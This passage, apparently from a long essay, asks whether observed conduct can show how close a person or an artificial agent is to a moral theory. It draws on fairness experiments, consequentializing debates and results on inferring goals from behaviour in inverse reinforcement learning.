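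Cappelen and colleagues considered three ideals. Strict egalitarians think each person should get half, and libertarians think each should get what they produced. Liberal egalitarians think each person's share of the total should equal their share of the investment, because people choose how much to invest but not their rate of return. Suppose one student invests 200 kroner, which quadruples to 800, and her partner invests 100, which doubles to 200. Of the total 1,000, her fair income is 500 for a strict egalitarian, 667 for a liberal egalitarian and 800 for a libertarian.

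The model assumes that each person holds one ideal and dislikes departing from it, increasingly so as the gap grows. If y is the amount a person takes, m the amount their ideal assigns to them and X the total, their utility is

γ × y − β × (y − m)² / (2X),

where γ is the weight on money and β the weight on fairness. Unless the person hits a limit by taking everything, the best choice is y = m + γX/β. The share they take is therefore their fair share plus a mark-up of γ/β, which is small for people who care a lot about fairness.

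If the student in the example takes 800, she may be a libertarian with no mark-up, a liberal egalitarian with a mark-up of 13% of the total, or a strict egalitarian with a mark-up of 30%. Her choice would differ between these cases if both partners had invested the same amount at the same rate of return. All three ideals then recommend an equal split, so she would take 50% as a libertarian, 63% as a liberal egalitarian and 80% as a strict egalitarian. The experiment varies the investments and rates of return across pairs, which makes it possible to separate the ideals from the mark-ups.

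Cappelen and colleagues estimated that 43.5% of the students were strict egalitarians, 38.1% liberal egalitarians and 18.4% libertarians, with standard errors of 7 to 9 percentage points. The share of strict egalitarians can exceed the 27% of proposals that were exactly equal splits because many students who thought an equal split fair still took more than half. About 35% of the students gave fairness so little weight that they would most often offer nothing, another 35% acted mostly in line with their ideal, and the rest compromised.

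People might also switch to whichever ideal favours them at the moment, which would make the ideals excuses more than motives. Switching this way would have justified taking an average of 59.3% of the total when the ideals could disagree and 50% when they agreed. The students took 73% when the ideals could disagree and 71% when they agreed, a difference that was not statistically significant. Cappelen and colleagues concluded that some students may have switched ideals, but not enough of them to undermine the estimates.

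In the model, a person can depart from a theory of fairness by acting faithfully on a different ideal, or by holding the theory's ideal but giving it little weight. A faithful libertarian and a greedy liberal egalitarian can both take 800 kroner, so their acts are equally far from liberal egalitarianism. Whether their motives are equally far from it depends on how the observer weighs a mistaken belief about fairness against a lack of commitment to it, and the data do not determine that weighting.

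Cappelen and colleagues could estimate how many students held each ideal, but they did not classify individual students, because 75 of the 96 offered less than any of the three ideals required. An observer could not use these estimates to tell how far a particular student was from liberal egalitarianism.

### Letting the data define the types

Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2018), in *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, collected enough decisions per person to classify individuals, without deciding the types in advance. They analysed the choices of 174 Swiss university students who attended two sessions three months apart. In each session, each student chose 117 times between two ways of dividing money with an anonymous partner. The partner had done nothing beforehand in 39 of these decisions, and in the other 78 the student chose assuming that the partner had just acted kindly or unkindly.

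In one of the kind cases, the partner could have imposed a split of 550 points for the student and 530 for the partner. Instead, the partner let the student choose either 1,050 for the student and 270 for the partner, or 690 for the student and 390 for the partner. Both options leave the student better off and the partner worse off than the split the partner could have imposed. A student who picks the second option after this kindness, but not when the partner has done nothing, is rewarding the partner.

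The utility function has four parameters. Two are weights on the partner's payoff, one for when the student is ahead and one for when the student is behind, and the other two are adjustments for kind and unkind treatment. Bruhin and colleagues fitted a finite mixture model, in which the population contains a fixed number of types, each with its own parameters. If type k makes up a share q_k of the population, and f_k is the probability that someone of that type would produce a given student's record, then the record's overall probability is the sum of q_k × f_k over all types. They estimated the shares and parameters by finding the values that make the whole set of records most probable. The probability that a given student belongs to type k is q_k × f_k divided by that sum.

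With three types, the model assigned almost every student clearly to one of them, and the types stayed much the same over the three months. With two or four types, the assignments were less clear and the types were unstable. The table gives each type's share of students and its weight a from the simple model, which is the amount a student would pay to raise the partner's payoff by 1 when the partner had done nothing.

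| Type | Share of students | Weight when ahead | Weight when behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly altruistic | about 40% | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| Moderately altruistic | about 50% | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| Averse to being behind | about 10% | not significantly above 0 | −0.78 |

The sum-maximising theory requires a weight of 1 in both columns. The strong altruists come close to this when they are ahead but fall far short when they are behind. The third type would pay 0.78 to lower the partner's payoff by 1 when behind.

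None of the three types is purely selfish, whereas Andreoni and Miller found 40 students who never gave anything. The prices in that experiment may explain part of the difference. A moderate altruist with a weight of 0.15 gives only if a token is worth more than 6.7 times as much to the stranger, and the highest ratio Andreoni and Miller offered was 4. At p = 1/2, 1 and 2, a moderate altruist would keep everything, as Cal does. Andreoni and Miller noted that students they called perfectly selfish might respond to a wider range of prices. The comparison has limits. Bruhin and colleagues warn that their model, built on choices between two options, may not carry over well to tasks where people can divide money freely.

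Bruhin and colleagues' results are good evidence that motives can predict behaviour. They used the types to forecast how 160 students would behave in further games about trust, reward and punishment. The three types, which have 12 preference parameters in total, predicted almost as well as separate estimates for every student, which required 640. One forecast failed. The model implied that people who are averse to being behind would never repay a partner's trust, since they place no positive value on the partner's payoff, but they did repay it when the cost was moderate. Something other than the model's four motives probably affected their choices.

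### Adding a Kantian motive

People may also ask themselves what would happen if everyone acted as they do. The economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull turned this thought, which resembles Kant's test of whether a principle could be a universal law, into a utility function. In the version that Rivero-Wildemauwe (2025), in *Trade among moral agents with information asymmetries*, uses, a person who plays strategy x against somebody who plays y has the utility

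(1 − κ) × π(x, y) + κ × π(x, x),

where π(x, y) is the payoff from playing x against y. The second term is what the person would earn if the other player also chose x. At κ = 0 the person cares only about their own payoff, and at κ = 1 only about this hypothetical case. An altruist's utility contains the other player's actual payoff instead, π(x, y) + a × π(y, x).

The token example can't separate the two motives. Suppose a coin toss decides who gets the 60 tokens, and each person chooses a gift before the toss. If the other person's gift is h, choosing g brings an expected payoff of (60 − g)/2 + ph/2. If both gave g, it would be (60 − g)/2 + pg/2. The Kantian weights the first payoff by 1 − κ and the second by κ, so the terms in g add up to (κp − 1)g/2. The Kantian therefore gives everything when κp is greater than 1 and nothing when it is less, which is the altruist's rule with κ in place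 of a. If Cal had made his three refusals before such a toss, they would imply that a is at most 1/2 if he is an altruist, or that κ is at most 1/2 if he is a Kantian.

A game in which the players move in turn does separate them. Take a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 4 while the other gets 0. The second player sees the first player's move before choosing. If the first player has defected, an altruist moving second gets 4a from cooperating and 1 + a from defecting, and so cooperates if a is greater than 1/3. The condition is the same if the first player has cooperated, so this altruist responds to both moves in the same way.

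A Kantian chooses a complete plan for moving first and moving second. One such plan is to cooperate when moving first and to return cooperation when moving second. If everyone followed it, nobody would defect first, so the reply to a defection would not affect the hypothetical payoff. Only the player's own payoff then matters for that reply, and defecting gives 1 while cooperating gives 0. A Kantian with this plan therefore cooperates with cooperators and defects against defectors.

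Somebody who cooperates out of altruism and punishes unkindness, which is one of the motives in the model by Bruhin and colleagues, does the same. To distinguish all three, an experimenter needs several different games and a way to find out what each player expects the other to do. Other games do distinguish altruism from Kantian morality. In Rivero-Wildemauwe's model of trade between a buyer and a seller, when every trade would benefit both sides, even a very small κ rules out the outcomes in which some trades fail, while altruism has to be fairly strong to rule them out.

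The economists Boris van Leeuwen and Ingela Alger have studied Kantian morality alongside social preferences such as altruism. Rivero-Wildemauwe cites their 2023 paper as evidence that Kantian preferences predict well in data not used to estimate them. Including the Kantian term κ in a model changes which theory a person appears to be near. If the model omits κ, an observer can attribute Kantian cooperation only to altruism or reciprocity, and a person close to a Kantian theory will look like a moderately good utilitarian.

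### What changes with artificial agents

An observer can run a program through thousands of situations, reset its memory between them, and test the cases where two motives lead to different choices. The assumption that behaviour maximises something is also more plausible for many programs than for people, because developers often build programs by minimising a loss, a numerical score for mistakes.

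Bontempi (2025), in *Ethics2vec*, infers the relative weight of two kinds of mistake from an agent's decisions. For example, a self-driving car has to decide whether an object ahead is a pedestrian or a bag. It computes a score and brakes if the score passes a threshold. Suppose that, over 1,000 encounters, lowering the threshold slightly would make the car brake for one more pedestrian and 50 more bags. If the current threshold minimises the car's expected loss, the decrease in loss from braking for the extra pedestrian must roughly equal the increase from braking for the 50 extra bags. Missing a pedestrian therefore adds about 50 times as much to the loss as braking for a bag.

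This method uses the inputs, the agent's actions and the correct actions. It estimates how fast the rates of correct and unnecessary braking change at the chosen threshold, then uses those two numbers to calculate the ratio of the two losses. In a simulation with 20 agents, Bontempi recovered ratios close to the true ones. In practice the observer also needs the scores or an assumption about them, because a log of actions at one threshold doesn't show what would have happened at another.

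Bontempi extends the method to agents that choose from a continuous range, such as a car setting its speed. The observer supplies the agent's control law, which states how the agent responds to each situation, and formulas for the risks that people care about, such as an accident or a late arrival. The method then calculates how much each risk changes with speed. If the car's behaviour minimises a weighted sum of the risks, these changes must cancel out once weighted. With two risks, this fixes the ratio of the weights, but with three or more, many combinations of weights remain possible.

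The inferred weights are those that would justify the behaviour in the place where it occurs, so they may differ from the ones the designers intended. In Bontempi's example, a car trained on empty roads in Arizona drives the same way in the centre of Naples. An Italian driver who accepts this driving implicitly puts a lower weight on human life than the American designers intended, because the same speed now endangers more people.

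Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning*, try to learn what each value means as well as how much weight an agent gives it. They do this in two steps:

1. The program receives pairs of action sequences, with a number stating how much better one serves a value such as sustainability. From these it learns a function that scores any action by that value.
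2. It then receives examples of one agent's behaviour and looks for the weights on the values that would make a similar agent behave in the same way. The output is a list of weights, one for each value.

The method assumes that an agent scores its options by a weighted sum of its values, added up over time, and chooses the option with the highest total. It also assumes that all agents understand the values in the same way. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested it only on simulated agents, whose true weights they knew. For simulated firefighters who balanced professional caution against saving as many lives as possible, it recovered the weights almost exactly.

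The method did less well with drivers choosing routes through part of Shanghai according to sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The learned agents chose the same routes as the originals, apart from ties, but some of the weights were wrong. One driver's actual weights for the three values were 0, 0.33 and 0.67, but the method estimated them as 0.148, 0.405 and 0.447. Routes that save fuel also tend to save time, so different weights can lead to the same choices.

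This error is serious when measuring distance from a moral theory. Suppose a theory requires equal weights of 0.33. The driver's true weights differ from these by a total of 0.67, but the learned weights differ by only 0.37. More driving data would not have corrected the error, because the experiment already used the drivers' complete decision policies rather than a sample of trips. The problem is a general one, and it has been proved that for some kinds of data no number of observed choices can determine the motives.

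The same result looks much better for prediction. When Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues compared random pairs of routes, including routes the driver would never take, the learned weights still ranked at least 95% of the pairs correctly.

### The motives on the list

A fitted model can attribute behaviour only to the motives that the researcher included. Cappelen and colleagues refitted their model with one fairness ideal left out at a time. Without liberal egalitarianism, the estimated share of strict egalitarians rose from 43.5% to 67.4%, and that of libertarians from 18.4% to 32.6%. Without strict egalitarianism, the estimated share of liberal egalitarians was 72.5%. The students' proposals were the same in every fit, so the estimated share of students who held a given theory's ideal of fairness depended heavily on which rival ideals the model included.

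The models that left out an ideal fitted the data clearly worse, so a careful researcher would have noticed the omission in this case. But a researcher can't detect a missing motive from the fit if it leads to the same choices as one already on the list, as altruism and Kantian morality do with the tokens.

Letting the data define the types solves only part of the problem. Bruhin and colleagues point out that earlier studies often assumed a selfish type and left no type for people who dislike being behind, so those studies could not have found what Bruhin and colleagues did. But their own types are combinations of four parameters that they chose beforehand, so a student who acted on a motive those parameters don't capture would still have been placed in one of the three groups.

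Andreoni and Miller's last session shows how a motive can go unnoticed. They gave 34 students fixed divisions of tokens, such as 10 for themselves and 130 for a partner, and let them choose each token's value, from 0 to 10 cents. A lower value reduced both payoffs, so anyone with a weight of zero or more on the partner's payoff would choose 10 cents. Eight students chose less at least once, mostly when the partner stood to get more than they did. The CES formula does not allow a negative weight on the partner's payoff, so if these students had faced only the ordinary decisions, fitting the formula could at most have classed them as selfish.

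## The view that conduct cannot show adherence to a theory

On the third view of what an observer can measure, conduct cannot show that a person adheres to a moral theory. A fitted model can miss the person's motive, and adding more decisions or more possible motives would not solve this. Two independent arguments support this view. First, some theories require people to act from the right motive as well as do the right thing, so a person can perform every required act and still fall short. Second, even among theories that judge only acts, several can permit exactly the same acts for different reasons, so a perfect record does not show which of them a person follows.

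### Theories that judge more than acts

Immanuel Kant gave the standard example in his *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). A shopkeeper charges everyone, even a child, the same price. Because honest dealing is also good for business, Kant concluded that the shopkeeper's conduct gives us no reason to think he acted from duty. Charging a fixed price accords with duty, but it has no moral worth if he does it only out of self-interest.

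A change of circumstances can sometimes separate the motives. Kant imagined a kind man who enjoys helping people until his own grief extinguishes all his sympathy. If the man still helps, Kant held, he does so from duty, and his help has moral worth for the first time. This resembles an experiment that removes one motive to see whether the behaviour continues. But later in the book Kant wrote that experience can never make us certain that duty alone moved someone, because even the most strenuous self-examination never fully reveals our hidden motives. The grieving man may be helping to keep his good opinion of himself, and asking him would not settle the matter because he may not know.

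Kant claims that we cannot be certain of a person's motives. This allows some motives to be much more likely than others. A shopkeeper who charges a passing traveller the fixed price when he could cheat him undetected gives better evidence of honesty than one whose neighbours are watching. An observer who reports a probability can therefore accept Kant's claim. But if a theory requires people to act from duty, no record of conduct can prove that someone fully adheres to it.

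Aristotle draws a similar distinction in book II, chapter 4 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, where he asks how people can become just by doing just acts, since anyone who does them would seem to be just already. He answers that someone can produce correct grammar by chance or at another person's prompting without knowing grammar. Similarly, he says, an act is just if it is the sort a just person would do, but to do it as a just person does, the agent must also know what they are doing, choose the act for its own sake, and act from a firm and unchanging character.

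Conduct is better evidence for some of these conditions than for others. Aristotle thought people acquire a just character by repeatedly doing just acts, so a long record of such acts is some evidence of a firm character. It is much weaker evidence that the person chooses just acts for their own sake, because fear of punishment could produce the same record as long as the punishment remained in force.

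Both philosophers find something lacking in the agent but do not fault the act. The shopkeeper charges a permissible price and Aristotle's beginner does a just act, so both acts belong to the permissible set R(K). Mill could have accepted this, since he also thought motives affect the agent's worth. W. D. Ross, in *The Right and the Good* (1930), denied that we can have a duty to act from a particular motive, because we cannot choose our motives at will. If Ross is right, someone with bad motives can still do everything duty requires, and the first argument applies only to people who also want to measure moral worth.

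### Turning a ban on lying into a ranking

The second argument starts from a technique for copying verdicts. Take a theory that forbids lying and permits everything else. It does not mention consequences at all, but philosophers have a recipe for building a consequentialist theory with the same verdicts, which they call consequentializing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* illustrates it with a theory that requires obedience to the Ten Commandments because God wills it. For the ban on lying, the recipe goes as follows:

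1. Count everything that would be the case if the agent performed an act as part of the act's outcome, including the fact that the agent has lied.
2. Rank every outcome in which the agent lies below every outcome in which the agent does not, and rank all the outcomes without a lie level with one another.
3. Permit an act if no available alternative has a higher-ranked outcome, and forbid it otherwise.

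As long as the agent has at least one honest option, this theory forbids every lie and permits every other option, just as the ban does. In *Consequentializing and Its Consequences*, Schroeder describes the result roughly as an instruction that each agent assign infinite disvalue to her own lies.

The ranking has to concern the agent's own lies. Suppose Abe could prevent Bert and Carl from lying by telling one lie himself. The ban still forbids him to lie. But if lies are equally bad whoever tells them, two are worse than one, so a single ranking for everybody would favour Abe's lie. Marius Baumann explains in *Going Algorithmic*, a chapter of his book *The Underdetermination of Moral Theories*, why giving one person's acts extra weight does not solve the problem. If Abe's lies counted for more than Bert's and Carl's together, Bert would have to lie whenever that would stop Abe from lying,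 which the ban also forbids. Consequentializers therefore give each agent a separate ranking. If the ban also forbids lying today to avoid telling five lies next year, the agent's ranking must change over time.

The philosopher Douglas Portmore stated the general claim as the deontic equivalence thesis: for any remotely plausible non-consequentialist theory, there is a consequentialist theory that gives the same verdicts. The verdicts must match for every possible act, including acts nobody has performed. If the thesis is true, no experiment on conduct could favour one theory in such a pair over the other.

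### Where the recipe fails

Campbell Brown argued in *Consequentialize This* (2011) that the recipe fails for some theories because no ranking of outcomes can copy their structure. Any ranking of a finite number of options has at least one at the top, so a consequentialist theory always permits something. An absolute ban on lying permits nothing when someone has to give one of three answers and all three are lies, whereas its consequentialist counterpart permits whichever answer ranks highest.

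Jamie Dreier, who defends the thesis, replies that theories that forbid everything are implausible, so the thesis does not need to cover them. Martin Peterson instead suggests a circular ranking, in which the first answer outranks the second, the second outranks the third and the third outranks the first. Each answer then has a better alternative, so the theory forbids them all. Brown denies that a ranking of outcomes can be circular. Peterson's solution also needs at least three options, because with only two, each would have to outrank the other.

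Sen's polite dinner guest, who will not take the largest piece of cake, raises a different problem, because politeness always permits some piece. While the big piece is on the plate, politeness permits both the medium and the small piece, so neither can rank above the other. Once the big piece is gone, politeness permits only the small piece, so it must rank above the medium one. Allowing circular rankings would not remove this contradiction, because it concerns a single pair.

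Redescribing the options avoids this problem. Dietrich and List show that a ranking always exists if each option's description includes the whole context. "The medium piece from the plate of three" and "the medium piece from the plate of two" then count as different options. For the plate of three, the medium and small pieces rank equally, above the big one, and for the plate of two, the small piece ranks above the medium one. These two parts of the ranking cannot conflict because they share no options.

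But the ranking no longer explains anything, because the same method works for any verdicts, including those of a code that required guests to take the biggest piece on Tuesdays and the smallest on Fridays. The ranking also doesn't extend to new cases. If the host brings out a plate of four pieces, somebody has to decide which ones are polite to take before anyone can add them to the ranking, whereas the rule "don't take the biggest piece" already covers them.

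### The same verdicts for different reasons

Dietrich and List's own representation of a theory specifies which properties matter and how they weigh against each other. It handles the cake example without this trick. If N(x, K) is the set of properties of option x that matter in context K, the theory permits x when N(x, K) weighs at least as much as N(y, K) for every available option y. The only property that matters to the polite guest is being the biggest piece available, and an option without this property outweighs an option with it. On the plate of three, the medium and small pieces both lack the property, so both are permissible. On the plate of two, the medium piece has it, so only the small piece is permissible. On a plate of four pieces of different sizes, the guest may take any piece except the biggest.

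If politeness means not taking the biggest piece on a plate, whether a choice is polite depends on the other pieces available. By Dietrich and List's definition, a theory is consequentialist only if the properties that matter belong to an option in every context, so no consequentialist theory can reproduce politeness unless someone redescribes the options. We can therefore learn something about the reasons behind verdicts from the verdicts themselves.

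Different moral theories can require the same acts, which Dietrich and List call the underdetermination of moral theory by deontic content. One of their examples is egoism, the theory that people should pursue their own good. On one version, what matters differs from person to person, so Ana's welfare matters when Ana chooses and Ben's when Ben does. On the other, what matters is always the welfare of whoever is choosing. Both versions require the same acts. Dietrich and List also prove that whenever a theory in their framework makes different properties matter in different contexts, another theory gives the same verdicts using one set of properties that matters in every context. Because the verdicts are the same, no record of conduct could show which of the two theories someone accepts.

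Conversely, one can "deontologize" a consequentialist theory, as Baumann describes it, by turning its verdicts into requirements on acts and explaining them without appealing to outcomes. The crudest version is a list with one command for every situation, which the philosopher Shelly Kagan compared to a shopping list. A more systematic version uses a few general duties, such as keeping promises and helping others, and varies their relative weights so that the stronger duty always matches the original verdict.

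Portmore makes a simpler suggestion for utilitarianism. Kant held that we must treat humanity as an end in itself. A Kantian could add that we do this if, and only if, we give everyone's interests equal consideration in maximising total utility. In the token example, this Kantian would permit exactly the gifts that the sum-maximising theory permits, reasoning that any other gift fails to treat both people as ends. Baumann notes that this works only if the principle is vague enough to allow such an interpretation. A theory on which right acts are those that benefit a particular chosen people, for example, could not be interpreted to agree with utilitarianism in cases where one of the chosen has to suffer for the benefit of others.

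Theories built to copy another theory's verdicts look contrived, and the philosopher Paul Hurley complains that the ranking in a consequentialized theory may explain nothing. In *The Big Picture in Normative Ethics*, Baumann replies that this is a point about how philosophers found the theory. Someone could have reached the same ranking independently, by adjusting their judgements about outcomes and acts until they fitted together. The complaint still has some force for an observer. Hardly anyone lives by a list of commands that a philosopher compiled to match utilitarianism, so an observer can reasonably treat that explanation of someone's conduct as improbable.

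But theories may also agree without anyone having designed them to. Derek Parfit argued in *On What Matters* (2011) that the best versions of three traditions support the same principles. He claimed that the principles everyone could rationally will, as his version of Kantianism requires, are also those that would make things go best if everyone accepted them, and those that nobody could reasonably reject. Many philosophers dispute the argument. *Moral underdetermination and a new skeptical challenge* (Baumann 2022) argues, without defending it, that its success would create a new problem. The three theories would still give incompatible explanations of why acts are right, and if the verdicts support them equally, we may have to withhold belief from all three. An observer would face the same difficulty with a donor whose whole record fitted all three theories, because the record would give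 no reason to credit her with one instead of another.

### Whether equivalent theories are really different

This argument assumes that two theories can differ even if they give the same verdicts, which Dreier denies. He thinks such theories are notational variants, like "100 degrees Celsius" and "212 degrees Fahrenheit". Schroeder reports an example Dreier takes from John Rawls. One person believes that equality helps to make an act right without making its outcome good, while another calls equality a good feature of outcomes and therefore a reason to choose them. Equality plays the same role in both views, and Dreier concludes that the two people don't disagree. More generally, he suspects that our idea of a good outcome isn't substantial enough to be independent of our idea of what to choose.

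If Dreier is right, the second argument fails, because there would be no further fact about which of several equivalent theories a person adheres to. Someone who would act as those theories require in every possible situation would adhere to all of them, at least as far as acts are concerned.

Baumann answers that moral theories also explain their verdicts, and explanations have a direction. Suppose an act treats people as ends exactly when it has the best outcome. A Kantian still holds that the act is right because it treats people as ends, while a consequentialist holds that it is right because it has the best outcome. We can't tell which property makes the act right from the fact that the two always occur together.

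Dreier can reply by consequentializing the explanation too. If a Kantian says that an act is wrong because it is disrespectful, the consequentialist can say that it is wrong because its outcome includes disrespect. Baumann objects with an example that Schroeder takes from Frances Kamm, who says that killing one person to save several is wrong because people are inviolable. Inviolability is a status people have whatever anyone does to them. A ranking of outcomes can count violations as bad, but this explanation differs from Kamm's because acts can cause or prevent violations but cannot create or remove the status.

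The case against calling the theories notational variants is even stronger when a Kantian theory copies utilitarianism. The Kantian theory gives an ordinary Kantian explanation of what makes acts right, and utilitarianism gives an ordinary utilitarian one. If the two were notational variants, the two traditions would never have disagreed about what makes acts right. Baumann also points out that nobody would define Fahrenheit in opposition to Celsius, as philosophers sometimes do with Kantianism and consequentialism.

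The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds a case from Frank Jackson in which people agree about how good every outcome is and still disagree about what to do. The result will be wonderful if Jackson raises both arms, all right if he raises neither or only the right, and dreadful if he raises only the left. He could raise both, but he knows that if he raises the left he won't raise the right. Some theorists say he ought not to raise his left arm, since the result would be dreadful. Others say he ought to, because raising it is part of the best thing he can do. Their disagreement suggests that "has the best outcome" and "ought to be done" are separate ideas.

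Baumann calls his case against Dreier tentative. The dispute over equality may be only about words. But it is much harder to believe that every pair of equivalent theories differs only in words, and one real difference is enough for the second argument.

### Measuring conformity to verdicts

Someone who measures acts can accept the whole argument and keep measuring. The expected distance D(P, R) depends on the theory only through its permissible sets. If two theories permit the same options in every context, then every behaviour profile is equally far from both, whatever weights the observer gives to the contexts. Ana, for example, is 6.7 tokens from both the sum-maximising theory and its Kantian copy. The figure is correct as long as the observer reports it as a measure of how well Ana's gifts conform to a set of verdicts. It does not show that she is close to being a utilitarian.

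This reply succeeds for distances calculated from permissible sets alone. It can fail if the observer also uses how bad each wrong act is according to the theory. For example, two rankings might both place every lie below every honest option, but one ranks white lies above malicious lies and the other ranks all lies equally. They forbid the same acts whenever an honest option is available, but a white lie may fall further short on one scale than on the other.

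Followers of theories with the same verdicts can also come to behave differently if their beliefs change. The Encyclopedia describes someone who thinks that right acts are those God wills, and that God, being perfectly good, wills us to maximise pleasure. This person and an ordinary utilitarian agree on every act. If the believer became convinced that God willed cruelty, they would have to accept that cruelty was right, while the utilitarian would not. An observer who then saw the believer's conduct change would learn something about the believer's reasons. Distances measured before the change would still be correct, because both people had been trying to follow the same verdicts.

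### Behavioural distance as a lower bound

The first argument, about motives, needs a different reply. Suppose a theory requires both the right acts and the right motive, and let B be the distance between a person's acts and the theory's verdicts. If M is a penalty for having the wrong motive, which is 0 for a perfect motive and never negative, then

total distance = B + M ≥ B.

An observer who knows B therefore knows the minimum possible total. For instance, Ben's gifts are 13.3 tokens from maximin. If a stricter version of maximin also required givers to care about the worse-off person, Ben would be at least 13.3 tokens from it whatever he cared about. For Kant's shopkeeper, B is 0, so the total could be 0 or more. Conduct can therefore show that someone fails to adhere to the theory, but not that they adhere to it.

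We also cannot use the bound to determine which of two people is closer to the theory. Under the sum-maximising theory, B is 6.7 for Ana and 13.3 for Dee. If Ana gave only to impress the experimenter, and that motive added a penalty of 10, her total would be 16.7. If Dee's motive were perfect, her total would still be 13.3, and she would be closer to the theory than Ana.

The reply also holds if the total is the larger of B and M, or the square root of B² + M², instead of their sum, because neither is ever less than B. But an average of B and M can be less than B. If acts and motives each count for half, Ben's total would be only 6.7 with a perfect motive, so the observer would have to use half of B as the lower bound.

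The lower bound holds only if a motive can never reduce someone's distance from the theory. It can fail for a theory that allows good motives to make up for bad acts. Suppose Ben cares about the stranger as much as maximin requires but misreads the instructions and thinks that tokens given at p = 1/2 are worthless to the stranger. A theory that excuses honest mistakes might treat his gift of 0 as no departure. In the formula, M would then be negative, and B could exceed the total.

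### When the motive changes what is right

For Kant and Aristotle, an observer can judge the act first and ask about the motive afterwards, but other theories don't allow this. The doctrine of double effect, which Baumann discusses as a tool for deontologizing, forbids some killings if the agent intends the death and permits them if the agent only foresees it as a side effect. Two pilots may drop the same bomb on the same factory, one to destroy it and the other to kill the people living next door. The doctrine may permit the first pilot's act while forbidding the second's. Mill would call this a difference of intention, but motives can also determine whether an act is right. Michael Slote, in *Morals from Motives* (2001), judges acts by the motives they express.

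The rightness function can represent theories in which motives matter. Dietrich and List allow a context to include facts about the agent, so the same decision with a different motive can be a different context with its own permissible set. But the observer does not know which context the agent is in, so they may use the wrong permissible set.

Suppose a theory requires people who care about the stranger to give all 60 tokens at p = 2, but requires people who would give only to humiliate the stranger to give nothing. Gus gives nothing. An observer who assumes that Gus means well will measure his act as 60 tokens from what the theory requires. But if Gus would give only to humiliate the stranger, his act is what the theory requires, and his total distance is only the penalty for contempt. If that penalty is less than 60, the observer's figure is too high to be a lower bound on Gus's distance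 from the theory.

The observer can repair the bound by calculating the distance for each possible motive and taking the smallest result. For a gift of 0, the distances are 60 and 0, so the bound is 0. For a gift of 20, they are 40 and 20, so the bound is 20, because that gift is wrong for both kinds of giver. The repaired bound is always valid, but it is positive only for acts that are wrong whatever the motive. If a theory permitted any act done from benevolence, the bound would be 0 for all conduct, and an observer who saw only acts would learn nothing about anyone's distance from the theory.

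A longer record can raise the bound if the person's motive stays the same. Suppose Gus makes the decision twice, giving 0 tokens the first time and 60 the second. Each gift taken separately is right for some motive, so the bound for each is 0. But if his motive was the same both times, his average distance is 30 tokens, whether he meant well or felt contempt. The observer can then say that Gus's acts are at least 30 tokens from the theory on average, without knowing which motive he had.

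## Whether choices can reveal motives and rules

An observer would have to know Gus's rule to infer his motive from his two gifts. But the rule is hidden too, and the gifts are the only evidence of it. An observer who gets the rule wrong is likely to get the motive wrong as well.

### Any goal fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a theorem about this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They split an agent into a reward function, which scores every action in every situation, and a planner, which takes a reward function and returns a choice for each situation. The reward function corresponds to the motive and the planner to the rule. They suppose that an observer knows what the agent would do in every situation, and ask which pairs of a planner and a reward function would produce that behaviour.

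Every reward function belongs to such a pair. To prove this, combine the reward function with a planner that ignores it and always returns the observed behaviour. Cal, who never gives anything, could therefore have any goal at all. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three pairs that fit any behaviour, which in Cal's case are as follows:

- He has no goal, and his planner is the bare instruction to give nothing.
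- He gets a reward of 1 for giving nothing and 0 for anything else, and he always picks the action with the highest reward.
- He gets a penalty of 1 for giving nothing and 0 for anything else, and he always picks the action with the lowest reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann call these pairs degenerate. Any other explanation can be reversed in the same way as the last pair. Cal could be trying to get rich and succeeding, but his choices would fit equally well if he were trying to get poor and failing as badly as possible. He could even be a pure altruist, who wants only to raise the stranger's payoff, but always picks the worst option for doing so. So without an assumption about his rule, his motives could lie anywhere between pure selfishness and pure altruism.

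Most people would reject the incompetent altruist and look for a simpler explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that simplicity does not pick out the right pair. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it, and argue in three steps:

1. A program that outputs a pair needs only a few more lines to output the behaviour, because it just has to apply the planner to the reward function. No pair that fits can therefore be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
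2. A few lines also turn the behaviour into any of the three degenerate pairs, so these are about as simple as a fitting pair can be.
3. Reversing both the planner and the reward function takes little more than two minus signs. A sensible explanation and its reverse are therefore about equally simple.

They also argue, without claiming a proof, that a sensible explanation of a human being is much more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify the person's mistakes. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full explanation would have to state how strong this effect is for each person, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

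The argument depends on the programming language, since in a specially designed language the right pair could have the shortest program. But its designer would already need to know the right pair. Watching the agent in more situations doesn't necessarily help either, because a planner can pick the worst action in every situation.

People nevertheless judge one another's aims and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions, not learned from observation, about what counts as roughly rational behaviour. One plausible assumption is that people don't systematically do whatever is worst for their own goals. This rules out the altruistic Cal and the other perfectly incompetent agents. The fitted models of social preferences rest on the much stronger assumption that people maximise a utility function apart from random errors. Any estimated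 distance between a person's motives and a moral theory depends on an assumption that the person's conduct alone cannot justify, though the theorem does not make the models' estimates worthless.

That assumption will never be exactly right. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that standard models usually treat people as neutral towards risk, though people often aren't. They cite experiments in which a wrong model of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred goals, and a better model led to smaller ones. They also discuss earlier work which found that mistakes about which options a person had can be catastrophic. For example, suppose someone gives 30 tokens at p = 1 because she has misread the instructions and thinks 30 is the maximum. An observer who believes she could have given 60 will conclude that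 she wanted equal payoffs, when she wanted to give as much as she could.

### What a perfectly rational agent leaves hidden

Even if an agent always chooses what is best for its goal, its choices do not fully reveal that goal. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which reward functions an observer could not tell apart even with unlimited data.

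Perfect choices show which actions are best, but not how much better they are than the others. For instance, Eve and Finn made the same choices in all three situations, although they put different weights on the stranger's payoff.

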